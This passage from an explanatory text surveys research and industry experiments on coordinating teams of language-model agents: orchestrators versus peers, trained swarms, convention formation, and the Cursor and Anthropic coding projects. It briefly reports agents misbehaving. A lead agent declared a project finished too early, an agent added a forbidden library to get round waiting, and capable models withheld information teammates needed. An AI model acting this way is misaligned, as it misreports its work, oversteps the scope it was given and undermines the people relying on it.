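Language models can also form conventions during use, with no change to their weights. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports experiments on groups of 24 instances of one model. The program repeatedly picked two instances at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each instance could see only its own last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. In De Marzo's experiments on majority agreement, by contrast, every instance could see the whole group's current choices.

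The groups still settled on one letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 population-wide rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2 70B, took longer. Groups of 200 needed about as many rounds as groups of 24.

The winning letter was partly predictable, even when single instances showed no preference. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, instances of Llama 3.1 70B began with M in 50.8% of cases, which is consistent with chance. An instance that matched its partner nearly always kept its letter, and one that failed to match nearly always switched. But after two failures, an instance that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this built up until the groups favoured M. A developer who tested single instances with empty memories would have found no bias.

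Ashery and colleagues next tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. They started with a group that had long agreed on one letter and added *committed* instances that always used the other. In experiments with people, about 25% of a group was enough to change everyone's choice. For the language models, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group started with. The lowest threshold, 2%, was a single instance in a group of 48 instances of Llama 3 70B. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned their weaker letter without any committed instances.

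These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the thresholds are unlikely to hold for current ones. The range matters more than the exact figures, because even Llama 3 and 3.1, successive versions from one developer, behaved differently. If a software fault keeps one depot on the wrong radio channel, it might have no effect on the others with one version and gradually switch the whole region to that channel with the next.

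### Training language models to work in teams

Most teams of language models have relied on written instructions, in which a person specifies the roles and sometimes the number of agents. In August 2025 Epoch AI predicted that models would instead learn to coordinate through training. It compared the written instructions to the trick of telling a model to think step by step, which became unnecessary once training had improved the models.

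Six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a detailed example in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on the model of that name. The report describes an "agent swarm" in which an orchestrator learns when to split a task, how many sub-agents to create and what to give each of them. Training changes only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their answers as part of the orchestrator's environment.

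Moonshot held the sub-agents fixed because it is hard to divide a team's reward among its members, a problem QMIX also addresses. Whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which sub-agents did good work. Training all the agents at once could also be unstable. With the sub-agents fixed, any improvement must come from the orchestrator's decisions.

The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf.

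The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the result. On its own it might not be enough, because an orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself and never learn that splitting the work helps. The first term therefore rewards it for creating sub-agents. Since this could lead it to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, the second term rewards completed subtasks. Both extra terms shrink to zero during training, leaving only r_perf.

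Moonshot also limits *critical steps*, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. Suppose a job takes one agent 40 steps. If the orchestrator spends one step dividing it into four equal parts, the job takes 11 critical steps. If one part needs 37 steps and the others need one each, the job takes 38, so the three extra sub-agents save only two steps.

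On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, and the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast. Because the comparison is with a single agent, it doesn't separate the benefit of training the orchestrator from the benefit of having more agents. Both tests also suit a team whose members have little need to consult one another.

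The May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no company in its sample besides Moonshot that openly described training its orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Others may do so without disclosing it. Moonshot has enlarged the swarm from 100 sub-agents to 300, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* help page now lists it as available with the newer K3 model.

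Kimi's swarm has an orchestrator in use as well as in training. The orchestrator learns to divide work, but the sub-agents don't learn to coordinate with one another. *s³* (2026), which is closer to the older research on teams, trains small language models in teams of four and compares them with models that learn alone. One of its two settings, decentralised exploration, is more like the depots' problem than web research under an orchestrator is. To keep the comparison fair in that setting, each training update uses either 128 teams of four or 512 single agents.

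### Copies as training partners

An agent that trains by self-play has a copy of itself as its partner. If an agency runs a thousand copies of that agent, each copy meets the kind of partner it trained with. The relevant Hanabi score is therefore the 24 points that agents earned with their training partners, not the 2.5 they earned with strangers. Separately trained agents and most groups of people lack this advantage.

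Copies still need a way to take different roles. Rashid and colleagues note that when QMIX agents share one set of weights, each also receives its own identity number so it can act differently from the rest. A depot's name and location can serve the same purpose.

The advantage lasts only while the copies stay the same. Suppose the agency updates 100 of its 1,000 depots, and the new version has learned a different convention. Two depots picked at random will then run different versions 18% of the time. If each convoy needs five such depots, 41% of convoys will rely on both versions. Fine-tuning (further training for a special purpose) could have the same effect if the agency used it only for the depots that serve hospitals.

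Language models probably lose less than Hanabi agents when versions mix. A Hanabi agent has learned only the game and can't explain its code, whereas different versions of a language model were trained on much the same human text and can ask each other what they mean. Kimi's orchestrator works with sub-agents that aren't exact copies of it, and Moonshot trained it first with small sub-agents and then with larger ones. But it gives them explicit tasks, so they don't have to guess its intentions. Before an update, the agency could pair the old version with the new one in simulated floods, as Hu and colleagues paired their agents, and then spell out in every depot's briefing any convention that failed.

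Instances with identical weights can also fail to coordinate when something happens that training didn't cover. Suppose the depots have learned that the nearest depot serves a town, and every simulated flood measured distance by road. A bridge fails, and the town is now 10 kilometres from Depot 14 by boat and 40 kilometres from Depot 15 by road. Depot 14 has been planning truck routes all day, so it leaves the town to Depot 15. Depot 15 has just read a message about boats, so it leaves the town to Depot 14. Both know the rule and the state of the bridge, but they never learned whether distance by boat counts. A short message between them would resolve this, if the link is working and either of them sees a reason to ask.

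## Orchestrators and peers in controlled tests of language models

Language model agents can send one another such messages directly, or they can report to an orchestrator that sends instructions back. Since late 2025, several research groups have compared the two designs by giving the same tasks to teams that differ mainly in how their members communicate.

### Five arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define five arrangements that cover the common designs. To see how they differ, suppose the relief agency wants a report on the drinking water in three districts. While working on the northern district, an instance learns that the mill bridge is out, which also matters for the other two. It also misreads one depot's stock of 40 tonnes as 400.

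- *Single agent*: One instance works through the three districts in turn. The news about the bridge is already in its context when it reaches the next district. So is the wrong figure, and later steps will build on it unless the instance notices the mistake.
- *Independent*: Three instances take one district each and never communicate. A final step joins their answers without comparing them. The news about the bridge stays in the north, and the 400 tonnes go straight into the report.
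- *Centralized*: An orchestrator assigns the districts, reads what the workers send back and gives them new instructions. The news travels to the orchestrator and then out to the other workers. The orchestrator can question the 400 tonnes, but if it accepts them, its next instructions to everyone may rely on them.
- *Decentralized*: The three instances exchange findings over several rounds until they settle on an answer. The news reaches the others in one step. Either of them can challenge the wrong figure, or all three can end up believing it.
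- *Hybrid*: An orchestrator directs the workers, but they can also write to one another. News can arrive by both routes, and so can errors. A worker may hear "400" from a neighbour after the orchestrator has corrected the figure to 40.

A decentralized team in this sense has less freedom than depots under local autonomy, because its members must agree on one answer. The comparison is therefore mainly about where a team combines and checks its information.

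### Teams of three on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues gave each team three workers and added an orchestrator to the centralized and hybrid teams. They tested nine models on six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Every arrangement had the same instructions and tools, and an average of 4,800 tokens for reasoning on each task.

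The table gives the average share of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks.

| | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

The often-quoted gain of 80.8% in financial analysis and the loss of 70.0% in Minecraft are relative to the single agent's score. The gain is a rise from 35% to 63%, and the loss is a fall from 57% to 17%.

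A financial question can be divided among workers, with one reading the news, another going through a company's official filings and a third looking at its operations. But Minecraft tasks are short chains in which each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six stones and crafts the wall. The orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

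Over all six benchmarks, decentralized teams solved 47.7% of tasks, single agents 46.6%, centralized teams 46.3%, hybrid teams 45.2% and independent teams 37.0%. On average, having an orchestrator made far less difference to a team than having members who communicated at all.

In three further tests on web research, Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from the same company. Each time, the team did slightly better with the weak model as orchestrator and the strong one as the workers than with the roles reversed. The differences were between 2 and 5 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. Still, they are a reason for caution about Zhu and Chen's finding that orchestrators cause most failures, since upgrading the orchestrator may not help most even if it makes most of the mistakes.

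### What "17.2 times" measures

In the same study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. In a Google Research post about the study, Kim and Liu (2026) describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and they credit the orchestrator with catching errors before they spread.

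The latest version of the paper defines the figure more narrowly, as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the agents' records. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. The figure also seems inconsistent with the paper's own classification of errors, in which independent teams have no coordination failures because they don't coordinate. Once Kim and colleagues took other measures such as efficiency into account, error amplification by itself no longer predicted how well a team did.

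The evidence that checking helps is stronger for mistakes in which agents forget or ignore something they had already established. Single agents did this in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% with an orchestrator and 11% with peers who could challenge one another. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12%, compared with 2% under an orchestrator alone and 3% among peers.

### When one agent is already good enough

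Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their results in which extra agents help less as a single agent's score rises, and the benefit disappears at a score of about 45%. In 15 of 16 cases on the software benchmark and a sixth benchmark, which tests command-line work, this rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat a single agent.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had also used both benchmarks to fit the formula. Each score rests on only 20 tasks, which leaves it uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The threshold comes from dividing one estimate, 0.040, by another, 0.236. The first could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.074 and 0.155, so the data barely constrain the threshold. The averages also include exceptions. Peers improved on a single agent's 63% in office work, and an orchestrator reduced a score of 34% on the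 command-line tasks to 28%.

The full formula accounts for about 37% of the variation in results that it wasn't fitted to. A much simpler one, which uses mainly the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36%. The full formula does pick the best arrangement in 87% of the cases it wasn't fitted to. But when Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on web research, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best. Peers did best with Gemini 3 Pro, an orchestrator did best with Gemini 3 Flash, and the two tied with GPT-5.2.

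The claims became more modest as the data grew. In January 2026, Kim and Liu described 180 combinations on four benchmarks and a formula that accounted for 51% of the variation. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), covers all six benchmarks and reports the lower figure. It presents the single agent's score as the main finding and calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

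Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator, an agent that operated the database, and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule most clearly predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points.

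The design of this particular team may explain part of the result. Its orchestrator had to plan without seeing descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent departed from the order as written about three quarters of the time. Yang and Shi had planned to fix this and rerun the test, but did not. Their result shows that a single agent's low score isn't enough reason to expect a team to help, but it doesn't show whether a better-designed team would have helped here.

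### Assigned work and self-chosen work

These studies mostly measure whether a team gets more answers right, but a team's speed also matters, and it depends on how the members divide the work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming jobs. In some teams, a computer program assigned the jobs before work began. In others, the agents chose jobs from a shared list and could discuss who would do what. Each team ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

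The possible gain in speed depends on how many jobs have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, puts the limit at

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that agents can do at the same time and s is the number of agents. Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast if p is 0.2.

| | Assigned | Self-chosen |
|---|---|---|
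| Median speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

Teams that chose their own work were typically slower than a single agent. Their members overwrote each other's files and started jobs before the code they depended on was ready. In one run, all three agents claimed the first job, which was to format numbers, and one planned to round to three decimal places while another planned on two. All the agents in a round acted at once, so none could see the others' claims when making its own. Teams that chose their own work also sent many more messages. One agent announced in 13 consecutive rounds that it was waiting for a job to finish.

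Letting agents choose their own jobs did have one advantage, shown in the last row of the table. When one agent was slow, others could take over the jobs it hadn't started, whereas a fixed assignment left everyone waiting.

The gap is probably larger than these figures suggest. Some self-coordinated teams ran out of rounds, while no assigned team did. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs 91 times for this reason and left out the ones that kept failing.

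But the assigned teams didn't have a director in the usual sense. The program was given the dependencies between jobs beforehand, divided the work without overhead and never had to revise the plan, like the script for a drone show. The experiment therefore shows the value of an agreed division of labour more than the value of an orchestrator. An agency that assigned each depot its own towns before the flood would get most of this benefit until bridges started to fail and the assignments had to change.

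### Up to 80 agents build a game

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave their agents predefined tasks, but in a larger experiment the agents had to work out for themselves what needed doing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all shared a forum and a code repository.

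Anthropic tried three prompts. One told the agents to form teams and work together. Another told them which teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. The third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

Two measures describe how the groups worked. Agents change the game by submitting *pull requests*, proposed changes to the code that take effect when someone merges them into the main version. The *merge fraction* is the share of these requests that the group had merged by the end. *Code sharing* measures how far an agent works on files that others have written too. An agent's score is the average share that others wrote of the files it has worked on, with each file weighted by the share the agent wrote. An agent that works only on its own files scores zero, while one that wrote 80% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.8 × 0.2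 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.9, or about 0.28.

The two measures have to be read together, because a group whose members never touch the same file can merge everything without trouble. Groups of 80 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 pull requests but left most of them open, often because they conflicted. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five models, combined a high merge fraction with a good deal of shared code.

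The prompts made little difference in comparison. This is some evidence that a team of agents doesn't need a chief, but the CEO prompt was a weak form of central command. It gave one agent a title, while the others could still post on the forum and submit code. A director with sole power to merge changes might have had more effect, for better or worse.

All the games were bad, too. They ran too fast for people to play and were very hard to learn. The measures show that newer models interfere with one another less, but not that they make a better product together.

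Anthropic got a more useful result from a separate experiment, in which 45 agents running on Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 software projects while sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were in places where the independent agents hadn't been told to look, and without those the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws. So the group gained mostly from choosing where to search, and the agency might similarly gain from letting some depots look for towns that nobody has called about.

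### Equal tokens or equal time

A fixed token budget generally favours a single agent over a team. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task and a centralized team averaged 27.7. If each has 4,800 tokens for reasoning, the single agent can use about 670 per turn and the team about 170. Agents in a team also have to leave some of what they know out of every message.

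Even this comparison may favor the teams. Kim and colleagues report that single agents solved 3.1 times as many tasks per thousand tokens as centralized teams, although the two had almost the same success rate. The teams must therefore have used more tokens in total, presumably on messages that the 4,800 figure doesn't include.

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) fixes the number of calls to the model during a search for better prompts. With 1,200 calls, a team that makes four calls at each step gets 300 steps, while a single agent gets 1,200. The team has to learn four times as much from each step to keep up, and according to the title, it does not beat the single agent. *PACE* (2026) lists several other comparisons with equal budgets. In most of them, a single agent, or a simple vote among separate answers, does as well as agents that debate.

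The choice of which tokens to count affects the result. In Yang and Shi's pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. A team reads even more, because several members read the same instructions, so a limit on all tokens would mostly have penalized the team for reading. Yang and Shi therefore limited only the tokens that agents wrote. When they removed the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times its typical number of tokens.

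Comparing systems with equal token budgets is right if computing power is scarce, but during a flood, time is scarcer. The tests with equal budgets also show little about jobs too large for one instance's context.

### From three agents to a thousand

Kim and colleagues also tried teams of up to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the benefit for Gemini 2.5 Pro levelled off or reversed earlier. From their data they derived a formula for the number of turns a team of n agents takes,

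2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula gives 157 turns for ten agents and would give about 400,000 for 1,000, which would make a budget of a few thousand tokens far too small. But it comes from small teams, including some in which every member talks to every other, and nobody would run a thousand agents that way.

Microsoft Research has tested a different design at that size, one without an orchestrator. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild large pieces of software from scratch in six hours. Each agent repeatedly reads what the others have done, announces a part it will work on, does the work, checks it and merges it into the shared version. If two agents announce overlapping parts, they sort it out by direct message.

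On the five hardest tasks in the benchmark, a single agent's software passed 19.3% of the tests on average. Eight agents reached 20.7%, 32 reached 26.5% and 128 reached 28.8%. On one of the tasks, pandoc, a document converter, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. So findings from teams of three don't set a limit on how many agents can usefully work together. But going from 128 agents to 1,024 added only about four percentage points, and because the experiment fixed the time and not the tokens, the larger groups could use far more computing power.

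Amdahl's law explains part of why the returns shrink. If 90% of a job can run in parallel, a thousand agents can finish it at most 9.9 times as fast as one, less than three times the limit for five agents. If 99.9% can run in parallel, the limit for a thousand agents is 500 times as fast. Flood relief is closer to the second case, because most work at one depot doesn't have to wait for another.

The amount each agent has to read also grows with the group. Agensh forwards each new finding or claim to every other agent. If each of 1,024 agents posts ten entries of 50 tokens, every agent has about 500,000 tokens to read, half of a large context window. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), from Meta, gives this burden as one of three reasons why large teams do badly. The others are that useful information gets lost among unreliable work and that individual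 agents fail. The paper's system coordinates agents through a shared medium. With equal computing power, it did better than a coordinator with sub-agents, a debate among all members, a simpler shared record, and agents that didn't communicate. It improved on every benchmark up to eight agents, continued to scale up to 128, and kept working when some agents dropped out midway.

Results for small teams haven't clearly changed with the newest models. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compared single agents with teams on planning power systems, using GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one set of runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent's and the team's plans cost the same for five of eight power systems, and the team's plan cost slightly more for the other three. That fits the idea that a team adds little on a job one strong agent can do alone.

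More capable agents don't necessarily cooperate better either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents had instructions to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information that other agents needed, a problem that a test of one agent's skill wouldn't have revealed. These models are old now, and Anthropic's game-building groups suggest that later ones cooperate better.

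In the Agensh groups, some division of authority appeared without anyone assigning it. With 128 agents, workers began to choose reviewers with relevant experience and return to them. With 1,024, several agents specialised in merging other agents' code. A worker would ask a few of them, hand its code to the first that gave a valid reply and cancel the other requests, so losing one specialist didn't stop the work. Zhan and colleagues didn't run an orchestrated group of the same size, so their experiment can't show whether an orchestrator would have organised this sooner or become a bottleneck.

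## Orchestrators and peers in large projects

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, tried both peers and orchestrators when its engineer Wilson Lin had groups of agents build a web browser from scratch. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin reported that he began without an orchestrator because he expected a fixed plan to be too rigid.

### Twenty agents and one lock

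In the first design, agents of equal standing shared one file. Each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A *lock* was supposed to let only one agent change the file at a time, so that no two could claim the same task. But agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the combined pace of two or three.

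Agents had to queue for the lock even though they had no director. If an agent working alone would hold the lock for a fraction f of its time, a group of any size can work no faster than 1/f agents working without waiting, because at that pace the lock is always in use. If waiting for the lock explains the whole slowdown, and the group worked at the pace of two or three agents, then each agent needed the lock for between a third and a half of its working time.

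Lin then removed the lock. Agents could read the file at any time, but their changes failed if another agent had altered the file since they last read it. This system broke down less often, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress. According to Lin, this happened because no agent was responsible for the hard problems.

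Each agent's caution may have been individually reasonable. If other agents change the code that a task depends on once every half hour on average, a five-minute task has an 85% chance of being finished before that happens, and a two-hour task has a 2% chance. An agent that wants to avoid conflicts will therefore choose the short task, but building a browser also requires long ones.

### Planners, workers and a gate

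Lin next gave the agents different roles. *Planners* study the code and create tasks, and can start sub-planners for particular areas. Each *worker* takes one task and finishes it. At the end of each cycle, a *judge* decides whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could now run at once.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the versions before the final one. In one, a single lead agent carried out a plan made in advance, and the slowest worker held up everyone else. In the next, the lead agent had to plan, start tasks, check on workers, review their code and merge it. It stopped at random, did work itself and declared the project finished too early. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs at once.

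The final version has a root planner that writes no code. Workers don't communicate with one another. Each has its own copy of the code and sends a single report, including any concerns and unexpected findings, to the planner that asked for the work. The planner can change its plans as each report arrives. Cursor dropped the judge because the agents were reasonably good at finishing their tasks.

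Cursor also dropped an *integrator*, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes. It was meant to apply one standard of quality to the whole project and keep workers from interfering with one another's merges. But changes from hundreds of workers then had to go through a single agent. Without the integrator, the system reached about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour. At that rate, an integrator would have had 3.6 seconds per commit, hardly enough to read a change, let alone judge how it affects the rest of a browser.

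Removing the gate meant accepting some mistakes. When Lin required every commit to be free of errors, one wrong character could stop the whole project, and many agents would rush to fix it and overwrite one another's repairs. So he let workers carry on and leave small errors to whoever was responsible for that part. He reports that the number of errors stayed low and steady, but recommends a final clean-up before release.

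### How well the browser worked

The agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. Two days after Cursor announced this, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the code into a runnable program, but the attempt failed with 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), embedding-shapes reports finding no version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 or so, and objects that Cursor had published no demonstration that others could reproduce.

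A hundred commits cover only six minutes at the system's peak rate, so a single error might have broken all of them. The search therefore doesn't show that the browser never worked. But Cursor had asked readers to take the result on trust, and the objection to that was fair.

Cursor soon added instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he followed them and got a working window. Google's home page and his own website were legible and mostly correct, with some badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign in the wrong place. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that the browser "kind of works". One of his engineers told her that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it.

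The browser wasn't entirely built from scratch either. In an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that the agents had chosen the existing software libraries it contained, and that he had never specified which parts they should write themselves. One agent had added a ready-made engine for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, to avoid waiting for other agents that were still writing one. This solved the agent's problem but worked against the project's purpose, which the instructions hadn't made clear enough. In later instructions, Lin named the libraries that agents must not use.

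The more serious challenge came from embedding-shapes, who built a browser with a single agent. Willison (2026) reports in *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”* that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for Cursor's, and used no outside libraries for Rust, the programming language of both projects. Willison calls it a very solid basic renderer. A skilled programmer guided that agent throughout, whereas Cursor's system ran for a week without help, and nobody ran the same tests on both browsers. Cursor's project shows that planners can keep hundreds of workers busy on one body of code, but not that the job needed that many.

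### Planners that contradict one another

Cursor's next test had a clearer measure of success. In July 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compared the system that built the browser with an improved version. Both had to recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code or the internet. Lin graded the results with tests the agents didn't know about. At the four-hour limit, the old system scored between 11% and 77%, depending on the models, and the new system between 73% and 85%. The new system later reached 100% with every choice of models.

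Every worker in the old system had a director, but the planners diverged. Lin calls it "split-brain" when two planners unknowingly build the same thing in different ways. In the run with the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced three separate packages for handling SQL, the database query language. One file had 7,771 conflicts between changes by 1,173 agents, while the most contested file in the new system's run had 47. The old system also made commits about 70 times as fast as the new one, so a high commit rate is poor evidence of progress.

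The new planners have to make design decisions themselves and avoid deciding the same question in two branches of the plan. They write their decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision refers to it. If two decisions conflict, another agent reconciles the documents, and the result reaches the affected code through the references.

Cursor also brought back part of the integrator's job. In January, Lin thought workers could resolve conflicts themselves. By July he had found that they usually overwrote the other agent's change or gave up their own, so a neutral agent now resolves conflicts for them. Unlike the integrator, this agent handles only conflicting changes.

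Both systems had planners, so the comparison shows how to improve a hierarchy but not whether peers would have done worse. Cursor also changed many things at once, which makes it hard to know which change helped most.

The choice of models affected the cost far more than the quality. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the job cost $10,565. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the workers, it cost $1,339, about two thirds of which went to the planner. A strong model may therefore be worth its price mainly for decisions that many workers will rely on. Claude Fable 5 used fewer tokens for planning than Opus 4.8 did, yet its workers used several times as many, and the run cost more. Lin doesn't establish why, but the plans may have left more for the workers to find out.

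### Sixteen peers build a compiler

Peers did much better in a project at Anthropic in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. The instances had no orchestrator and could not message one another. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

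An agent locked a task by putting a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software that stored the project rejected the second claim, and that agent had to pick another. Each task had its own file, so an agent was held up only if it tried to claim a task that was already taken. In Cursor's first design, every agent needed the same file, whatever its task. Carlini also had slightly fewer agents and a newer model, so the locks may not explain the whole difference.

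The tasks came mostly from tests, which are short C programs with known results. A failing test gives an agent something to fix and a way to tell when it has succeeded. With hundreds of failing tests, the agents could easily find separate work. They still needed to claim tasks, because if 16 agents choose at random among 300 tests, there is a 33% chance that at least two choose the same one.

Carlini's agents usually took the next most obvious problem, much as Cursor's peers had preferred easy tasks. But the easy tests run out, and a difficult one stays on the list until an agent fixes it. This may be why the compiler project kept making progress, whereas the browser project had stalled.

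Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small program, such as a database. They got stuck when they moved on to the Linux kernel. Because the kernel was one giant task, every agent met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini got them moving again by changing the test. GCC, an established C compiler, could already compile the kernel correctly. The new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If not, the agent could give some of those files back to GCC and try again until it found the file that caused the failure.

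Suppose the new compiler gets 40 of the kernel's files wrong, and each agent tests it on a random 5% of all files. Each agent has two faulty files to find on average, and two agents share a faulty file only about one time in ten. An agent can find one faulty file among 100 in about seven attempts by halving the group each time. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and the agents needed another technique for those.

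Carlini therefore still divided the work centrally. He worked out how to split the kernel, which he could do only because a finished compiler already existed. He also gave several agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code and writing documentation. The agents managed without a director as long as he kept giving them problems they could solve separately.

Tests also have to cover everything that matters. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. Lin had let them through in the browser project, because hundreds of agents would have had to wait for every repair. The finished compiler had faults that a list of passed tests could easily hide. For example, the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off.

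### A lead that waits for its subagents

Anthropic's Research feature, launched in 2025, uses an orchestrator for a different kind of work, searching for information to answer a question. If the orchestrator waits for all its subagents before it continues, the slowest one delays the whole search.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) mentions a case where one worker takes two minutes and another takes twenty. A lead that waits for both can't use the early answer to redirect the slower worker. Cursor's planners avoid this by reading each report as it arrives.

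Using several agents can bring only a small gain in accuracy when the single agent is already strong. On BrowseComp, the web research test that Moonshot also used for its trained orchestrator, Anthropic reports a score of 86.57% for Claude Opus 4.6 with several agents and 83.73% for the best single-agent set-up, which is about a sixth fewer failures. The subagents also do a lot of extra reading and writing. In Cursor's SQLite runs, workers accounted for at least 69% of the tokens, and usually for more than 90%.

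Even when subagents don't save time, they can help the lead by keeping material out of its context. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues that this is their main value in long projects, though he draws on only one real incident. Lin likewise suspects that Cursor's system scales well mainly because planners never see the details of the code and workers never have to remember the whole plan.

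Anthropic warns that the same filtering often loses critical details in summaries when subagents' findings have to pass through the lead several times. It still recommends trying an orchestrator first for most uses, and using a shared store of findings where agents need to build on one another's discoveries.

### Files, tests and boards in place of a director

A shared store can take over passing news between agents, and it keeps working if any one agent stops. Anthropic's 45 agents that looked for security flaws used a forum in this way. They also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but a separate central agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Google chose a similar combination for its programming tool Antigravity. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes agents that coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

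The forum group's advantage over independent agents came mostly from searching more of the code. A director might have closed much of the gap without a forum by assigning the independent agents a wider area to search.

Agents that respond to one another's posts can also go on replying without getting closer to an answer. One writes a finding, a second comments, the first replies, and both keep using tokens. A director could tell them to stop. When there is no director, Anthropic recommends setting a rule in advance, such as a time limit or stopping when several rounds have produced nothing new.

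Software for merging separate changes works well on code, where most changes affect only a few lines. But Chroma's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* reports that when agents edited shared notes in ordinary language, merging threw away more finished work than any other method the company tried. Agents summarise and reorganise such notes, so two useful edits may not fit together line by line. The relief agency should therefore give each delivery its own entry in a table instead of having a thousand depots revise one written plan.

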